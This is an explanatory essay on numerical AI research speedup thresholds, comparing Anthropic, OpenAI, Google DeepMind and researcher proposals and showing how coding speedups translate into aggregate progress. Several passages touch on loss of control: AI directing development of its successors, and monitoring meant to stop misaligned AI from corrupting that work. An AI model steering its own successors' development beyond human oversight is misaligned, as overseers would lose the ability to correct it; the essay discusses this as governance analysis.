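# Choosing a numerical AI research speedup as a warning threshold

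## What a speedup threshold is and what it is for

An AI research speedup threshold is a multiple, such as 1.5x, 3x or 10x, at which AI research has sped up enough that somebody has to act. The idea comes from AI developers and safety researchers who expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A *speedup multiple* is how many times faster something goes than it would at a stated baseline. The number means little unless its user says what is speeding up, because one programmer's output, one laboratory's rate of improvement and the progress of the whole field can speed up by very different amounts in the same year.

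### How AI helps to build AI

Companies that build large AI models improve them mostly by testing ideas. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a different mixture of training data, writes the code to test it, and runs an experiment on specialised chips, usually with a small model first. If the result looks good, the change goes into a large training run, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Progress therefore depends on the quality of the ideas, the speed of the coding, and the computing power (compute) available for experiments and training. Having more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

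AI systems now take part in most of these steps. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI's share of approved code there rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The figures also show that the share of research work AI did by itself, under only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

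Those percentages measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. A laboratory could hand over nearly all its coding to AI and still improve its models at the old pace if a shortage of chips held up its experiments. Research can also accelerate substantially well before it is fully automated, which is the main reason to track speed separately. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected that the company's argument did not account for this possibility.

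### The basic terms

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of computing power to train a model to a certain score, and a year later needs only 50. That saving is *algorithmic progress*, or software progress, which is improvement from better methods, data and software at constant computing power. If the laboratory also triples its stock of chips over that year, its *effective compute* grows sixfold, because effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

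*Aggregate progress* is improvement in AI capabilities from all causes combined. If the score of the laboratory's best model rises from 140 to 155 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the 15-point gain is aggregate progress. The index alone cannot show how much of the gain came from chips and how much from ideas.

The *baseline rate* is the pace a speedup is measured against. If our laboratory averaged 15 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and gained 30 points in 2026, its aggregate progress ran at 2x. Against a slower stretch of 10 points a year, the same gain would be 3x. If the extra points came from a large purchase of chips, the 2x would not be evidence of AI doing research. Counting it as an AI research speedup therefore requires *attribution*, a judgment that AI's research work caused the faster progress, which would not have come from more staff, money or computing power.

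A *trigger* is a stated observation that obliges someone to take a stated action. For example, a rule might require a laboratory to notify the government within 30 days if its aggregate progress exceeds twice the baseline rate over twelve months. Many published thresholds are not triggers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds and calls them "communication tools, not triggers for action". The first is the point where a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers, which is a vivid comparison but not one that any laboratory is going to test.

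### The feedback concern

Speedup thresholds address the worry that AI progress could feed on itself. AI systems that are good at research add to a laboratory's research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those add still more. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the first step could be. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day, and a human researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, though the estimate could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction. It assumes expert-level AI systems that cost no more to run than today's. Such systems do not yet exist, and current ones still fail some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

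Whether the loop then speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality *A* as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where *E* is effective research labour, λ describes how well additional labour adds up, and β how strongly past success makes further improvement harder. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, exceed 1. A value of r above 1 means that a doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles software efficiency.

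Past data on three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and algorithmic progress is then more than ten times faster than today.

This tenfold figure is the output of a simple model that starts from full automation, not a proposed threshold. It is also uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for r extends below 1, where progress slows down. The estimates come from years in which computing power also grew rapidly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains credited to software may have come from hardware. The model also leaves out shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs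 that take months regardless of the researchers' ability. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, which seems fair.

On this view, faster progress is dangerous because safety measures and government oversight do not speed up with it, a problem Clymer and colleagues call "adaptation lag". They put the preparation time for most safety practices at over two years. At a 2x rate of aggregate progress, two years would bring four years' worth of baseline progress; at 10x, they would bring twenty. Some responses lag more than others. In cybersecurity, attack and defence may both move at the speed of software, but Chan and colleagues point out that a biological virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and administered.

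Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, raises a serious objection to treating speed as the danger. It accepts that handing AI practical control over the development of its successors would be a bad idea, but argues that current debate has stretched this narrow risk into suspicion of any use of AI to improve AI, a longstanding practice in the field. The objection is strong against anyone who treats a speedup as proof of lost control, but weaker against the argument from adaptation lag, since two years of progress in one leave a regulator equally short of time whether people or machines direct the research. A speed threshold addresses that shortage of time, while loss of control needs separate measures.

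### Why a number, and who would use it

A numerical threshold is less open to dispute than a verbal one. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown an ability to "materially accelerate" AI research, but a company and a regulator can disagree for months about what "materially" means. A threshold that specifies a multiple, the quantity measured and the baseline lets outsiders compare laboratories. Because the developer commits to it before knowing the result, the developer also has less room to explain away an awkward one. Advance commitment matters more here than in most regulation because the kind of acceleration Chan and colleagues describe would outpace normal policymaking.

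A number may also help people agree on a rule even if they disagree about the future. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the US think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the disagreement over slowing AI research comes from different predictions of how much acceleration is possible. Someone who expects AI to speed up research only slightly gives up little by accepting a rule that takes effect at a 3x speedup.

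Developers are likely to be the first users of a threshold, and some have written speed thresholds into their own safety policies. Auditors could check a developer's claim that it remains below the threshold, and governments could attach legal duties to it. The possible actions burden developers to very different degrees. A report to a government takes little work, so a false alarm does little harm. An audit takes more staff time and exposes trade secrets. Chan and colleagues list stronger measures, including safety conditions for continued development, isolated computer networks for some automated research, and options to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also mention limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period, which would make the speedup number a limit rather than a warning. Fist and colleagues would rather redirect resources than stop research.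 When a laboratory exceeds a threshold, it would move staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work, to defences in society at large, or to spreading existing AI more widely. One number can hardly suit all these actions, because halting a laboratory requires stronger evidence than sending a report to a government.

### What governments are being asked to measure

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reporting to governments and outside auditors. Some of the information would help judge whether an intelligence explosion, their term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less, is likely. This part would cover how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold research back, and how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. To help detect the start of an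 explosion, companies would report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of progress, for example in algorithmic efficiency. They would also report on oversight, including how they decide to widen internal use of their research systems, who supervises those systems, and what incidents have occurred.

The Institute for Progress lists five categories of information:

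- general AI capabilities and the science behind them;
- AI's ability to do AI research in particular;
- each company's use of AI in its research;
- risk management and incidents;
- the documents that describe how models ought to behave.

The third category contains the item closest to a speedup measurement, which is the rate at which a company's models improve, expressed in effective compute and broken down by source, such as algorithms, data and the different stages of training. This breakdown would separate some causes of progress from others, but it would not show whether a person or an AI system had found a better algorithm. That would also require the fraction of AI contributions, which is on Chan and colleagues' list. The two groups differ on whether disclosure should be mandatory. Fist and colleagues would keep it voluntary for the first three categories and legally require only information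 about risk management, incidents and model behaviour. This is a weak arrangement for a threshold meant to be binding, because a company nearing the threshold could stop publishing.

Neither group names a number. Chan and colleagues write that a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion is "tricky and remains an area for future work". Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop guidelines that include risk thresholds. They mention a set amount of capability improvement over time as one possible type, but they say explicitly that it is an illustration and not a proposal.

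### Why the number is hard to set

An actual measurement helps explain their reluctance. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's aggregate progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised the team. The estimate depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when the data include other laboratories' models. The central estimate would have exceeded a 1.5x threshold, but the 1.4x estimate would not have.

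The baseline is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any multiple measured against it. METR also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain. The multiple also depends on which quantity is measured. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, but even accurate answers would measure a different quantity from the 2x. A threshold of "3x" could be far below one of these figures and well above the other.

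### The position at the end of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, and it is disputed whether the company has reached it. Anthropic's August risk report said its models had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that the July models already had, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition, in a filing quoted by Hyperdimensional. Some researchers at rival companies doubt METR's result, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR by promising the company's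 own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute warned the Prime Minister, in a letter published on 30 November, that automated research could substantially accelerate AI progress as early as 2027. The institute plans to present draft voluntary standards on monitoring, research transparency and risk management in the coming weeks, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia.

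## The thresholds already written down

Anthropic's test of two years' progress in one is among a handful of speed thresholds that AI developers and researchers have written down. Developers include theirs in safety frameworks, which list the capabilities each company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. The leading companies agreed to set such thresholds under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and new laws such as California's SB-53 increasingly require the frameworks. But according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), companies have chosen their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so outsiders struggle to compare them or to check whether a company has crossed one.

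### A danger line at 3x and a pause at 2x

The proposal with the most explicit reasoning came from outside the companies. Davidson (2025) gives two numbers in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note he calls rough. Both are multiples of a laboratory's pace of software progress in 2020–23.

Davidson would treat AI as very dangerous once it could triple that pace. Suppose a laboratory had been taking 12 months to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. At 3x it would take 4 months, and over a year the requirement would fall to an eighth instead of a half. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, successive OpenAI models, in one year with no increase in training compute. The jump would also start from models that may already be close to posing extreme risks. Prompting, fine-tuning and the software tools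 around the model would also improve three times faster.

His other reasons are that he thinks a 3x pace would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of research tasks, and that he expects progress could become much faster still soon after a laboratory reaches 3x. These are judgments, and they don't give a reason to choose 3x over, say, 2.5x or 4x.

The lower number provides a safety margin. Davidson wants a laboratory to pause development when it observes a 2x speedup, unless it has already adopted protective measures. He defines 2x as three years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months. For the laboratory in the example, that means an eightfold fall in training requirements. The long window makes it less likely that a lucky run of discoveries will trigger a pause. If AI is very likely the cause of the speedup, luck matters less, and one year's progress within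 six months is enough to trigger one.

The 18-month version requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Davidson expects the cause to be fairly obvious to laboratory staff, and suggests randomised trials and staff surveys to settle doubts and give outsiders some visibility. A laboratory that was still unsure would pause at least while it investigated. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is unusual among the published thresholds.

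The long window delays the warning, however. If a laboratory's speed rose steadily from 1x to 3x over 18 months, its average would reach 2x only when its current speed reached 3x, leaving no margin. Davidson recognises that a sudden acceleration would make the 2x warning ineffective, so he adds a second one based on what AI can do by itself. In his example, a laboratory tests its AI on ten research tasks and argues that a model unable to complete five of them will not speed up progress significantly. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and still triple software progress, so it does not have to measure the speedup itself.

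The protective measures that would let a laboratory continue are demanding, and include security against a well-resourced state, monitoring good enough to stop misaligned AI from corrupting the development of its successors, and a responsible outside organisation that approves high-stakes decisions. Davidson gives lower priority to a self-imposed limit on how fast overall capabilities improve, which a laboratory could exceed if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

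### Anthropic's doubling and its revisions

Anthropic also uses the number 2, but applies it to aggregate progress. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and its changelog dates the earlier changes. Version 2.0, from October 2024, introduced a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. On 31 March 2025, version 2.1 split that threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper, called AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute.

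Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, described the doubling as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could refer to either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, of 2 April, specified that it meant the progress of capabilities. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of updates that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog refers to "some substantive changes".

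The changelog's description is more accurate, because the baseline changed too. Anthropic removed the years 2018 to 2024 from the definition and instead compared progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Outsiders can estimate how fast AI improved in a past period, but they have little way to check a company's estimate of how fast AI would be improving today without those contributions.

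Versions 3.2 and 3.3 made no listed change to the threshold, but version 3.4 added a second comparison. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, where "extended" means at least three model generations. Suppose the company would expect to gain 10 points a year on some capability index without AI, and its best earlier run was 15 points a year. A gain of 22 points would have met the threshold under the April wording, because it is 2.2 times the expected rate, but it would not meet the new one, because it is only about 1.5 times the best earlier run.

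Anthropic explains the change with a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays constant or slows. The company does not want to count this as the start of dramatic self-improvement. Excluding this case suits a threshold aimed at adaptation lag, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because the laboratory would depend heavily on AI to keep up its pace. Anthropic made the change a month before the risk report in which it said its models had not crossed the threshold. The timing does not prove a motive, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it shortly before reporting against it.

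The policy also explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If compute triples and algorithms become three times better in a normal year, effective compute grows 9x. A year at double the rate brings two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81x, not 18x. The company warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research need not double its output.

The faster pace doesn't have to last for any minimum period, and an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. It need only be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff, compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. But continued progress must also seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it "could". Anthropic would also consider the threshold met, regardless of speed, if its models could replace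 all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. The company plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems would search for problems, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its models will not cause catastrophic harm, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. It promises to delay development if needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise does not apply in a close race with a careless rival, though Anthropic says it would still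 strongly consider pausing.

### OpenAI's fivefold speedup

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This definition describes extra labour but gives no speedup multiple. Reaching the High level calls for tighter security.

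The Critical level has two alternative indicators. OpenAI's leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of the step from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks. The lagging indicator is closer to a measure of aggregate progress than of software progress, because a new generation's gains can also come from more compute. A model must be "causing" the improvement, but the threshold includes no test for this.

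On paper, the consequence is the strictest in any of the company frameworks. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The same rule applies at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's handling of its Astra model suggests what it means in practice. After finding in August that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI kept many Astra workloads stopped until they met new security requirements, while others continued, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. A Critical finding for self-improvement might likewise stop part of the company's research for some weeks.

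A May 2026 LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both indicators come too late. The first leaves little time to act, because by then a model already does AI research better than the best humans. For the second, the post takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that speed jumps straight to 5x and stays there. It concludes that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the halt. Six months at 5x gives two and a half years' worth, but the objection still holds, particularly since the post predicts that speeds of 10x or 20x would follow quickly.

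The post also argues that nobody could measure the threshold. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, say how to establish that two improvements are equivalent, or specify the number of months. Even the best-measured trend in the field is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) is 4.5 to 14.3 months. From this the post suggests that a 5x acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty". The figures don't fully support this, since the interval spans a factor of about three, but much recent progress comes from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely.

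These two complaints conflict. A lower multiple such as Anthropic's would take effect sooner, but measurement error could hide a 2x speedup much more easily than a 5x one. The complaint about who does the measuring applies to any multiple. According to the post, outside organisations had evaluated every tracked risk in the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 except self-improvement. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protections, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

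As a replacement, the post proposes a halt when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled human two months, with a 50% success rate. Two months is roughly the time a good researcher needs for a paper at a leading conference. An independent body would judge whether AI had reached this threshold, using METR's measure of task length. The threshold would be concrete, but Anterola and colleagues note that by May 2026 METR's tests contained only a few tasks that the best models could not complete, which made the results less reliable.

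OpenAI appears not to have replaced the 2025 wording. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework, but the announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security and did not mention the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to its April 2025 update. In November OpenAI published further safeguards for models in development, including training without internet access and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), but these do not limit how fast the next model may improve.

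### Limits without a multiple

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns speed but has no number. It appears in version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the version that Anterola and colleagues compared with rivals' policies in July 2026. The threshold applies to a model that the company has used to accelerate AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework links this to the third security level on its scale. The wording sets a historical baseline and requires that AI caused the change, but the company could argue that a 1.5x or 3x speedup was insubstantial without contradicting anything it had published.

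Two proposals from the end of November 2026 would limit development by means other than a speedup multiple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A regulator could verify a waiting period more easily than a multiple, because the regulator would need only dates and records of use. But the wait limits how often one generation of models can help build the next, not how much each generation improves, so each jump in capability could still be larger than the last.

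OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to exceed a set capability level. The proposal limits capability rather than speed, so a company could reach the next level as quickly as it liked if its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

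### A proposed common floor

Anterola and colleagues look for a number that all three companies have, in effect, already accepted. They propose as a threshold a model that causes AI progress "at least five times faster than trend during at least three months", based on the least demanding of the companies' rules. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its fivefold pace yields the same progress beyond trend as Anthropic's doubling for a year, but requires more advanced AI. Google DeepMind's rule is compatible with this threshold because it doesn't define "substantially".

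The proposal is a minimum, and any company could keep a stricter rule. Its main advantage is that outsiders could check it. It would measure aggregate progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and compare each company's recent gains with that company's trend over a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If the baseline moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise it, and progress might never cross the threshold. By the proposal's calculation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, stayed well below the threshold.

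A floor that every company already accepts cannot be much stricter than the most permissive company's rule, and this one is open to the same objection that a fivefold speedup is late for a warning. It would still tighten OpenAI's rule if the company meant six months by "several". Benchmark scores also cannot show that AI caused the acceleration. The authors suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have accelerated too, and whether the company has suddenly begun to use more compute. They add that faster progress might justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it increases the risks of misuse. A company could also delay a release to stay below the line, in which case auditors might need to see models before the public does. The proposal sets no penalty for crossing the line, since enforcement would require an oversight body that does not yet exist.

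### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Quantity and multiple | Baseline | Duration | Attribution test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, danger line | Software progress, 3x | The pace of 2020–23 | None; the ability is enough | AI could cause the speedup | Very strong protective measures |
| Davidson, pause | Software progress, 2x | The pace of 2020–23 | 18 months, or 6 if AI is highly likely to be the cause | AI is a plausible cause | Pause unless protections are in place |
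| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Aggregate progress, 2x | The rate expected without AI, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | None; a forecast is enough | Automation plausibly explains much of it, and further acceleration seems likely | Stronger safeguards and outside review; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Generational improvement, 5x | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" | A model causes it; no test given | Halt until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
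| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI progress, no number | "Historical rates" | None given | Use of the model leads to the acceleration | Third security level |
| Anterola and colleagues | Aggregate progress on a benchmark index, 5x | Trend over a fixed past period | At least three months | A model causes it; supporting evidence needed | Basis for audits; no penalty yet |

Anthropic's 2x threshold is higher than Davidson's 2x pause line because it measures aggregate progress, while his measures only software progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, or 9x in total, so doubling the pace means an 81x year. If compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve 27x, which is three years of software progress in one. On these figures, Anthropic's 2x corresponds to Davidson's danger line of 3x. At his pause line, algorithms would improve 9x and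 compute 3x, or 27x in total, which is only 1.5x in aggregate progress. OpenAI's 5x would require software progress at about nine times its normal pace. This conversion can be used to rank the four thresholds, but it ignores their different baseline periods and would change if compute contributed more or less than half of normal progress.

A higher threshold does not always come with a stronger obligation to stop. Davidson asks for a pause at the lowest of these speeds, while OpenAI links a halt to the highest. Anthropic's threshold lies between them and has the weakest obligation to stop. A company could therefore adopt a lower threshold than OpenAI's and still be less likely to interrupt its research.

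## Which speedup is being multiplied

Suppose AI lets a laboratory's staff write code five times as fast. Its researchers might then be about 1.47 times as productive, its algorithms might improve about 1.21 times as fast, and the overall capabilities of its models might improve only about 1.09 times as fast. For the same laboratory in the same year, a company could truthfully advertise 5x and report 1.09x to a regulator. A rule that sets a threshold of 3x without naming the quantity therefore lets the company choose which speedup to measure. The conversion from software to aggregate progress, which allowed a ranking of the published thresholds, is only the last of these steps.

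### From faster coding to faster researchers

Researchers also choose what to test, interpret results and talk to colleagues. If AI speeds up only the coding, everything else takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup S:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of working time that the task took before AI, and s is how many times faster the task has become. If coding took 40 of every 100 hours and is now 5x faster, it takes 8 hours. The other work still takes 60, so the researcher does in 68 hours what used to take 100, which is a researcher productivity multiple of 1.47x.

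Faster coding soon stops helping much. At 10x the researcher reaches 1.56x, and even instantaneous coding would give only 1.67x, because the other 60 hours remain. Making a researcher 3x faster requires AI to speed up at least two-thirds of the work, and 10x requires at least 90%, however fast the AI is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar distinction in its model of AI research. Greater efficiency yields more AI research work from each unit of computing power, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Those human-only tasks eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve. In Amdahl's terms, capability raises f, which can change the result abruptly. If AI were still only five times faster at each task but its share of the work rose from 40% to 90%, the researcher's speedup would rise from 1.47x to about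 3.6x.

The formula is easy to misuse. In the example, coding takes 8 of the 68 hours after AI arrives, or about 12%. An analyst who asked staff how they spend their time today and used 12% for f would underestimate the speedup, getting 1.10x instead of 1.47x. An analyst could also overestimate the speedup by counting all the extra output as a gain. When code takes less effort to write, people write code they would not have written by hand, such as a fifth version of a chart, and much of it adds little to the final result.

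Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra output reaches the end of the process. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, which kept secret AI users out of the comparison group as far as possible. With all three generations of tools, output rose by these multiples:

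| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (finished work submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

In this sample, a 2x threshold would have been crossed easily if it were based on commits, but not if it were based on releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that people still have to review the code and decide what to launch. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, is 0.25. Inputs are substitutes above 1 and complements below 1, so at 0.25 a shortage of either limits total output.

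The gains shrank further when measured by app use. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 onward, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

The study is good evidence that gains in code output overstate gains in finished software, but the drop from 2.8x to 1.3x is not a conversion rate for AI research. The study does not cover internal software, such as an AI laboratory's research code. It also compares people who chose to adopt AI with people who had not, and it can judge software quality only indirectly. And unlike the software in the study, a better training method does not have to attract customers before it improves the laboratory's next model.

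### From more productive researchers to better algorithms

If ideas arrive three times faster and the laboratory has the same number of chips to test them on, most of the additional ideas have to wait. The laboratory can test them on smaller models or drop the less promising ones, but the additional ideas will still produce less on average than the first ones. Adding workers also leads to more duplicated work, and some experiments cannot start until others finish.

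*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The paper also explains how to infer the value of extra labour from a laboratory's budget. If the laboratory divides its spending to maximise research, a 1% increase in one input raises research output by that input's share of spending times 1%. For example, if staff and experimental compute each take half the budget, 1% more labour gives about 0.5% more research. If those shares stay the same as labour grows, research rises with the square root of labour, so 4x the labour gives 2x the research. If staff take only a third of the budget, research rises with the cube root of labour, and 4x the labour gives about 1.6x the research.

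The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls the square root a "reasonable starting guess" in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Under that guess, the 1.47x researcher speedup becomes a 1.21x speedup in algorithmic progress.

For his own calculations, though, Greenblatt uses a percentage tax. He defines 3x labour acceleration as AI help that is as useful to the company as having its employees work three times as fast as they could with only the AI publicly available in January 2023. The tax applies to the part of the multiple above 1, which is 2 at 3x. A 25% tax leaves 1.5, and adding back the 1 means algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt expects the rate to rise in brackets, as with income tax, because each further doubling of labour makes compute scarcer.

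A laboratory with 3x labour would be past Davidson's 2x pause line under one of the two rules, but short of it under the square-root rule, which gives a speedup of only about 1.7x.

A reader's comment also points out a gap in Greenblatt's definition. Reasoning models learn partly from data that other AI systems produce or grade, and faster employees may be unable to replace this. Read literally, the definition could therefore mean that fairly old models had already more than doubled labour. Greenblatt answered that he counts only work that employees do or typically would do. That brings the number closer to what most people mean by a speedup, but excludes one way AI could accelerate research. A later comment suggests covering both by testing for either 2x on the work people would otherwise do or overall AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast.

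### From better algorithms to aggregate progress

Growth in computing power supplies much of AI progress, and faster researchers do not immediately bring more chips. If algorithms normally supply a share *a* of progress, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then

aggregate speedup = a × algorithmic speedup + (1 − a)

Greenblatt attributes two-fifths of AI progress to algorithms. His 3x labour, which became 2.5x algorithmic progress after tax, therefore gives 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6x aggregate progress. The result would be 1.8x without a compute bottleneck, 1.4x with a 50% tax, and 1.3x if algorithmic progress grew as the square root of labour. For 10x labour he estimates about 3.2x, which implies a tax of nearly 40%; the square root gives 1.9x. The laboratory with 5x coding ends up at 0.4 × 1.21 + 0.6, or about 1.09x. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates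 that a 1.6x engineering speedup in April 2026 yields a speedup of about 1.15x in overall AI progress.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve 3x in a normal year, so each contributes half of aggregate progress. Doubling the aggregate pace therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and a 1.5x algorithmic pace gives only a 1.25x aggregate pace. On the same figures, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean five years of 9x growth, or about 59,000x, in a single year. Compute would supply 3x of that, so algorithms would have to supply nearly 20,000x, which is nine normal years' worth of algorithmic progress.

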